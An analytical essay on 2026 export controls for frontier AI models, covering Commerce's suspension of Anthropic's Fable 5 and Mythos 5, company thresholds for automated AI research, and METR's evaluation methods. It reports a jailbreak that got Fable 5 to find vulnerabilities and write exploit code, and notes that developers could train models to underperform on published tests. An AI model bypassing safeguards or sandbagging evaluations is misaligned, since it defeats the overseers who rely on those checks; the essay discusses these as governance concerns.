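At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Lutnick. It required the company to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). That included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*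 (2026). It couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick loosened the order on 26 June. His second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but was holding back at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want such a process to become the long-term default. OpenAI got permission for a broad launch on 8 July, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a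 De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

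### A jailbreak report from Amazon

The order began with a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests so that a model does something its safeguards should block. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known. It later ran the same tasks on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including OpenAI's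 GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit reproduced it, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. If Anthropic's tests are right, a Chinese company already had a model with the ability described in the Amazon report, so keeping Fable from foreigners denied them very little of that ability. The order would then fail the lower half of the test that Goodman and colleagues devised for supercomputers in 1995. The stronger case for a control concerned what Fable might do if someone removed all its safeguards. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

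The government has not published an assessment that would settle the matter. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on a risk evaluation, not on a phone call from Amazon. When asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the testers at CAISI. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

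Anthropic got Fable back online by training another classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The announcement describes no change to the underlying model. Commerce was judging the whole product, including its classifiers. A compute count doesn't measure safeguards, and neither does a test of the bare model's research ability, so either one would have given the same result for Fable and Mythos, and the same result on 12 June and 30 June.

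That makes sense for access over the internet, where every request passes through the provider's filters, but it would be a mistake for exports of weights, since the recipient can run the model without those filters. The EU does not count safeguards when it decides whether a model belongs in its systemic-risk class. An export rule based on ability would have to specify whether it measures the model with or without safeguards, and might need one test for weights and another for access.

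### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The second provision fits the order poorly, because the order covered Canadians and Britons as well as Russians, and Lutnick didn't identify any military-intelligence use. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has often used is-informed letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking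 equipment to particular buyers in China, but never on this scale.

Both provisions apply only if export law covers the model. The regulations define technology as information "required" for the development, production or use of an item, and Lutnick didn't say which item Fable or Mythos was required for. The definition includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording back to at least 1996. A file of weights fits the definition better. The abandoned 2025 control treated weights as technology, and Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, agrees that they are the best fit. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable, so controlling them would affect only its foreign employees, some of whom Anthropic might need to fix the problem.

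Rozenshtein also considers a theory that sending a model's answer to a foreigner might itself be an export if the answer contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled items that they could help to make. In automated AI research, the theory would cover help with designing a controlled chip more easily than advice on training a better model, because BIS enforces its controls on chips but not its entry on weights.

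BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that using software on someone else's server is not an export unless the user receives technology or source code. It added in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it. On that view, a Fable user who only gets answers has not received an export.

Commerce could reply that a customer who collects enough answers can distil the model and so obtain much of what the weights contain. This concern is serious in practice, given what US agencies allege about Chinese companies and Fable. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can laboriously work back from object code towards the source, yet the regulations leave object code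 out of the definition of a deemed export. If that possibility doesn't make access to object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let BIS regulate remote access to items that export law already covers. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today, though a court might decide that Congress was only clarifying a power BIS already had. The bill would settle the dispute over access but not the one over technology, since BIS would still need to show that a model is a covered item. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. In its November 2026 rule on rented computing power, BIS avoided the question of whether it can regulate remote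 access by attaching the licence to the shipment of the chips.

No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports its argument that the government had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the main sanctions statute. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Commerce could therefore send another such letter, and the recipient would face the same legal uncertainty.

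### The classified cyber benchmark

Trump's executive order contains a capability threshold, although Lutnick's letter didn't use it. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials whether a model scores high enough to be a "covered frontier model".

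The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could run a laboratory's experiments by itself but was mediocre at breaking into computers might fall outside it. The two abilities probably overlap, because both depend heavily on writing and debugging code, but a government concerned about AI research ability would want to measure it directly.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that developers might not know in advance whether their models would be covered, and that nobody outside government would get to comment on the criteria. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU, whose criteria are public. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. CAISI has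 since published its test results for Kimi K3.

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained. Officials briefed a handful of companies. Others worried that firms that hadn't been briefed wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew so little about, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* lists what remains secret: the companies covered, the criteria and the trusted partners who get early access.

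The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents, as *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported in September. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In early November the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents despite an agreement to do so, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. At the start of December outsiders still didn't know the passing score or what kinds of task the benchmark contains.

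Companies are still using the process. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review and that Altman called the experience productive. The submission may not have been entirely voluntary. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the executive order.

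### The case for acting on ability, and the case against

Commerce acted within three days of Fable's release, in response to a specific report about what the model could do. A compute threshold would have covered Fable from the start or not at all, depending on how many operations its training used, and neither the severity of the jailbreak nor a better classifier would have changed that. Because Commerce acted on ability, Anthropic had a problem it could fix. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* defends the government's benchmark on similar grounds, and describes tests that detect when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold as a sturdier basis for review than Biden's 2023 order.

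The order was fast partly because it took the form of an is-informed letter. Kessler said that such letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Lutnick could have sent a letter just as quickly about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Critics mainly complained that nobody could tell what the rule was. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because the government had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that even the administration didn't know what a company would have to do to release a model as capable as Mythos. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in statute. Several bills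 in Congress would attempt this in different ways.

Commerce had also acted against only one company, which the administration was already fighting. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. The pressure on OpenAI two weeks later suggests that the concern went beyond Anthropic, but OpenAI received only a request, not an order backed by criminal penalties like Anthropic's. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, points out that the letter of 30 June sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

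Most of these objections concern secrecy and discretion, and would apply equally to a secret letter about compute. But measuring ability leaves more room for discretion. Anthropic and the government looked at the same jailbreak and reached opposite conclusions about its severity, whereas two teams counting training operations would rarely disagree so much. A company that suspects bad faith can also check an operation count against its own records, which it can't do with a classified score.

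The uncertainty also hurts customers. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict American controls push buyers towards foreign suppliers, as happened with satellites and night-vision equipment. An 18-day shutdown without warning gives any business outside the United States a reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model in reserve.

### Publishing the parameters in category 0Y521

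Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could act just as quickly, but with less secrecy, by publishing a control under 0Y521 once it has identified the technical parameters that worry it. This temporary category is for items that BIS wants to restrict before it has settled on a permanent entry. The Y stands for the product-group letter, so a model classed as technology would go under 0E521. A listing lasts for one year, and BIS can extend it twice. In January 2020, BIS used the category for software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images.

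For hacking, the entry might set a success rate on a defined type of attack, and state how much inference compute testers must allow and whether the safeguards are on. For research ability, it could do the same with research tasks. Developers could then test a model before release and apply for a licence in time. The entry would cover every company, and BIS would have to defend its numbers in public. The entry would not settle the dispute over remote access.

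Publishing the parameters would also give developers a target to stay under, as the chip limits did for Nvidia. A company could train its model to do badly on the listed tasks, or put little effort into testing it. Officials could keep the test questions secret and publish only the type of task and the pass mark. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a similar system, in which the tests stay classified but developers can use a public screen, based on either compute or ability, to check whether their model is due for review.

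### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents, chip designs and computing clusters, and the rest concern solar energy and biomedicine. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure.

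For large models the main criteria are size and rank. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict the core technology of models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. Important data means information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Exame's *China propõe limitar exportação de IA* (2026), which draws on the Associated Press, reports instead that size or leading-edge ability would be enough for a restriction, and that China would prohibit exports of agents meant for uses such as defence and of core technology for models trained on sensitive national data. A 3-trillion-parameter model trained without sensitive data would therefore be restricted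 under Exame's account but would not meet the criteria in The Straits Times' account.

Neither account mentions training compute or the ability to do AI research. A parameter count is even easier to establish than a compute total, because anyone who has the weights can count the parameters, but it is a worse guide to ability. A developer could build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, 200 billion of them active, and train it on as much text as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. That model would take nearly twice as much training compute as K3 and still be under the limit. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would have been far below the limit.

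The ranking criterion can catch a small model that performs very well, and it keeps up with the technology without anyone revising a number. It also makes a company's legal position depend on its competitors. A model in ninth place could drop out of the controlled group because two American companies released better ones, and a model could enter the group merely by becoming popular. Which models are controlled would also depend heavily on whose rankings the ministries accept.

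The draft's treatment of access is nearly the reverse of Lutnick's.

| Transfer | China's draft | US letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A foreigner uses the model through a website, app or programming interface | Not in itself an export | Licence needed |
| The developer runs the model on its own servers abroad | Export, possibly with an automatic licence | Licence needed |
| A foreign company receives the model to run it abroad | Export, subject to control | Licence needed |

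China would also exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers. That should cover the published version of K3, even though it is well over the size limit. As with the 2025 American control on weights, a company could avoid the restriction by publishing its model. China's leading developers already publish many of their models, so the exemption could cover a large share of their best work. The rules would affect closed models and larger future ones more. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

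The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The ministries set no date for the final list, and the restrictions did not take effect automatically when the consultation ended. But since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, even for deals already under way, and state the recipient, destination, intended use and estimated value. The requirement also covers some transfers of intellectual property and changes of ownership, according to a trade lawyer in Shenzhen quoted in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026). It lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, so Chinese officials will have a record of companies' exports before deciding which exports need a licence.

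## How AI companies define a threshold for automated research

Neither Lutnick's order nor China's draft list depends on whether a model can do AI research. The most detailed attempts to define that ability come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each has a safety policy that lists dangerous abilities and the precautions the company intends to take once its models have them. The companies wrote these thresholds to guide their own development and security, not to control exports. But an official drafting an export rule would also have to describe research ability in terms that someone can check.

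### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024 because it feared that AI might advance faster than anyone could assess the risks. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company split the threshold into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth of training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

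The entry-level test soon became hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below AI R&D-4, but admitted that ruling out that level took assessments "more subjective than we would like". A job is a poor measure because it combines many skills. If a model writes code faster than any new recruit but fails to notice when an experiment has gone wrong, assessors have to decide whether it counts as a replacement for the recruit.

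Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0. The new test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI abilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In version 3.1, published in April, Anthropic specified that it meant the first.

A company could cross the threshold on the productivity reading long before it crossed the one Anthropic meant, as Anthropic's example shows. In an ordinary year, compute grows 3-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If compute still grew only 3-fold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient (81 / 3), which normally takes three years (3 × 3 × 3). Researchers would have to make discoveries three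 times as fast, and even tripling their productivity might not be enough if they had to wait for chips to run their experiments.

Version 3.4, in July, dealt with another ambiguity. Version 3.1 compared the pace of progress only with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose a company's models once improved by 10 points a year on some index, would now improve by only 6 without AI's help, and in fact improve by 12. The pace would count as doubled, although it is only 2 points a year faster than before. Anthropic did not want to count such a case, because progress may continue at the same rate if other factors keep slowing research as much as AI speeds it up. Version 3.4 adds a second comparison, with the fastest pace the company has sustained without significant AI help over at least three generations of models. In the example, progress would now have to reach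 20 points a year.

Under the text of version 3.4, Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways:

- **Replacement.** Its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.
- **Acceleration.** Anthropic observes or expects progress at double both comparison rates. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

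Anthropic acknowledges in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its staff and readers found two serious ambiguities within five months, and the company could fix each with a new version. BIS has usually taken about a year between revisions of its chip controls, and an exporter that misread an ambiguous rule in the meantime could face penalties.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

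OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for what the company calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

OpenAI defines its Critical threshold as fully automated AI research and gives a leading and a lagging indicator for it. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI suggests this might mean four weeks per generation.

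That implies a baseline of 20 weeks, but the length of a generation depends on the dates chosen. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, announced o3 in December and released it the following April. The step took 14 weeks from preview to announcement, or 31 weeks from preview to release. A fifth of a generation could therefore be anywhere from about three to six weeks.

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the lagging indicator for leaving "generational improvement" and "several months" undefined, and for coming too late. Waiting seven months at five times the 2024 pace would allow almost three years of progress. The essay proposes halting development when models succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months, as measured by an independent body.

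OpenAI may soon change these definitions. In August 2026 it was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and EU law, has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control, but none named for self-improvement.

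### Google DeepMind's two levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level if Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level if it can take over all the work of "any team" of Google researchers working to make AI more capable, at roughly comparable cost.

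Google does not quantify "substantially". "Any team" probably means whichever team one picks, but a lawyer could argue that replacing a single team is enough to meet the threshold.

Google also explains why it may use its own research progress as evidence. When it tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks, it has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its testers to bring out the model's abilities. It does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so if its own researchers can't get much acceleration from a model, others probably can't either. That reasoning is much weaker for a government, because a testing office would have far less experience than Google of using models for research and could easily underestimate what a foreign laboratory would get from the same weights.

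### What each definition measures

The three companies' definitions measure three different things: the work a model can replace, the help it gives researchers, and the pace of progress.

| Threshold | What it measures | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Work replaced | All research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Pace of progress, observed or expected | Double both comparison rates |
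| OpenAI High | Help to researchers | A strong mid-career engineer for each researcher |
| OpenAI Critical, leading indicator | Work replaced | A superhuman research scientist |
| OpenAI Critical, lagging indicator | Pace of progress | Five times the 2024 pace for several months |
| Google acceleration | Pace of progress | "Substantially" above historical rates |
| Google automation | Work replaced | Any Google team that improves AI capabilities |

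The same model could meet some of these thresholds and not others. If AI doubled Anthropic's pace of progress while people still chose all the experiments, the company would meet its own threshold and probably Google's acceleration level, but neither of OpenAI's indicators for Critical. If lawmakers used the phrase "automated AI research" without choosing one of these measures, the courts would have to choose.

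### Duties once a model crosses the line

The duties most relevant to export control are those that protect model weights from theft. RAND, an American research institute, has a five-level scale for such protection, and two of the three companies refer to it.

Google recommends RAND's security level 3 for models that accelerate research, which may involve preventing any employee from acting alone to access the weights. It expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, so a thief with only the weights would gain less. It recommends level 4, including extra measures to isolate the weights, for models that automate research, because anyone with such a model and enough chips might quickly reach far more dangerous abilities. But Google says the whole industry must adopt level 4, and it allows itself weaker security if that matches the protection of similar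 models elsewhere, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

At the High level for self-improvement, OpenAI's framework requires only security controls. For biology and hacking, it also requires safeguards against misuse before release. The security controls include strict access limits, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits, but OpenAI doesn't specify which attackers they have to stop. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

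OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might meet its Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI also announced that, after tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. According to eWeek, it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. This was narrower than a halt to all development, and OpenAI had not established that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still working on the update in August.

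Anthropic's duties are less strict. It says it will pursue ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development work and use AI to look for threats in those logs, test its models' alignment, and get better at finding jailbreaks. It launched the security projects by April 2026 and completed the jailbreak goal on 6 October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. None of these plans commits the company to a particular level of protection for its model weights. Anthropic addresses that only in its recommendations for the whole industry, under which developers should be able to argue that even top-tier states could not cause catastrophe by stealing a model. Anthropic thinks this would probably require RAND's level 4, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

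In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It now commits to delays only in certain cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle and says the change broke promises that people had relied on.

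All three companies also allow weaker precautions when a competitor's comparable model has weaker ones. Goodman and colleagues used similar reasoning for their lower bound on supercomputer controls, since protecting something achieves little if rivals can get an equivalent elsewhere. Anthropic's recommendations also contain something like the 2025 list of favoured countries, because developers that belong to a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights.

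The security rules in a company's policy are meant to prevent theft, so a company could follow them fully and still sell its weights to a customer in any country. An export licence requirement covers that sale but does little to stop a thief. The 2025 control on weights was meant to address both problems by making security a condition for using its exception.

### METR's criticism of Anthropic's evidence

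Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed that argument in May with access to additional private material and found the published evidence inadequate to support it.

Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and how Anthropic had framed the questions. Its own earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. More fundamentally, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

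METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By then it had results from its own tests of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any important field. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. An export official who had to rely on a company's own report would have had only that evidence.

### Anthropic's declaration in November 2026

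Anthropic estimated in its next risk report, in August, that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, describes it as plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

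On the same day, METR published a broader assessment and found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Anthropic agreed that it had met the threshold, but on a different basis. In its October prospectus for a planned public share sale, the company had said that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 10 November it removed that sentence and announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

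In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic says the model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a particular model, while the other statement concerns the company's rate of progress. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. It said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

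Acting on expectations has a clear advantage, because by the time better test scores show faster progress, the research behind them has already happened. In its 2 November filing, Anthropic admitted that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had occurred.

### Whether an outside official could apply these definitions

A licence requirement has to attach to an item, such as a file of weights. The definitions based on the pace of progress describe a company and its research, so they are the hardest to turn into an export rule. BIS could not tell from Anthropic's declaration which weights need a licence. It could cover every model from a company that had crossed the threshold, but then a small model for summarising documents would need a licence along with the model that did the research.

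The pace of research also depends on resources that a buyer may not have, such as chips. The same model weights could accelerate research a great deal at a company with 100,000 chips and very little at one with 500. Anthropic's definition is also hard to apply because nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI. Officials would have to estimate this to judge how much of any speed-up came from AI.

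Officials would need a lot of private information to check a company's claim. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help other developers go faster, according to the redaction summary in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redacted material included forecasts for future models, and officials would need these to check a claim based on expectations. A government with legal powers could demand the forecasts in confidence. But, as with the classified hacking benchmark, it would then have trouble justifying its decision in public, because the justification might give rivals useful research advice.

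OpenAI's High level is about how much a model helps researchers, which officials could study in a trial. They could give two groups the same projects, with one group using the model and the other using only the tools of 2024, and compare the results. The trial would be slow, and few researchers still work as they did in 2024. The officials would also have to decide how much extra output equals the help of one good engineer.

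The replacement tests are easier to adapt because someone with a model's weights can give it a research task and check the result. As written, they still depend on the company's own researchers. A model might replace all the researchers at a 20-person laboratory working on one narrow problem, but not the thousands at Google. American officials also might not know what a Chinese developer's researchers do or how much they are paid. A public rule could avoid these problems by specifying the kinds of research work, the standard of the result and the maximum cost, and applying them to every company's models.

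The companies' policies give no evidence of how an export rule based on AI research ability would work under pressure, because their own executives normally decide whether a model has crossed a line. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it, and the board can overrule them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that policy, notes that the policy relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Anthropic's declaration did not trigger an automatic pause or limit sales. If it had triggered a licence requirement for the company's foreign researchers and customers, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to wait for more data before making it.

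## Measuring research ability: task tests and the METR study of Anthropic

If an export rule applied to models that can do certain kinds of research, officials would need tests they could run on any developer's weights. METR, the evaluator that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, has built the best-known tests of this kind, which compare a model's results on research and programming tasks with those of human experts. In late 2026 METR also measured how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much AI contributed, which it could do only because Anthropic gave it access.

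### RE-Bench

METR published RE-Bench in November 2024 to compare how well AI agents (models that can run code and use other tools) and human experts do the engineering work of AI research. One of its seven tasks is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model without changing the result. Another is to run small training experiments and use them to predict the best settings for a much larger one.

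These tasks have no single right answer, so METR gives graded scores. The starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. A participant who gets halfway between them scores 0.5, and one who beats the reference scores more than 1. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR designed the tasks so that most experts could make progress in eight hours. In METR's trials, 82% of the experts' eight-hour attempts scored above zero, and 24% matched or beat the reference.

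Whether agents or experts scored higher depended on how long they had. With two hours per task, the best agents of late 2024 scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts were slightly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours, spread over several attempts. A rule that required a licence for models that outperform experts would have covered these agents if the test lasted two hours, but not if it lasted eight.

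### How METR calculates a time horizon

A benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, and scores on its replacement are not comparable with the old ones. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers proposed a common scale for tasks, the time each one takes a person. They applied it to a combined set of tasks from RE-Bench, 66 very short tasks, and a larger set called HCAST.

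METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish a task in two, four and eight hours, it counts as a four-hour task, because the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8 is 4. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

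The testers then run the model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, within limits on time and tokens. They check the runs for cheating and fit a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the results. When t equals h, P is one half. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which P is 0.8. For example, if h is four hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of finishing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of finishing a 16-hour task.

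That model's horizon is one hour or four depending on the success rate required, so a legal threshold would have to specify the rate. A company that wanted to leave a model unsupervised would care more about the horizon at a 99% success rate. METR doesn't report that figure because measuring it would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, though people often take it to be the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The measure also averages over uneven abilities. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's professionals start each task without background knowledge, so someone who already knew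 the project would probably need less than two hours for a two-hour task on this scale.

### Running out of hard tasks

In early 2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's tasks at the time ranged from one second to 16 hours, according to its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Models reached the top of that range about a year later. In March 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

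METR estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, which requires many tasks both shorter and longer than that. Its suite had very few tasks above 16 hours, so a handful of results determined the estimate. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR called it "extremely noisy", according to Understanding AI. METR now labels every measurement above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable.

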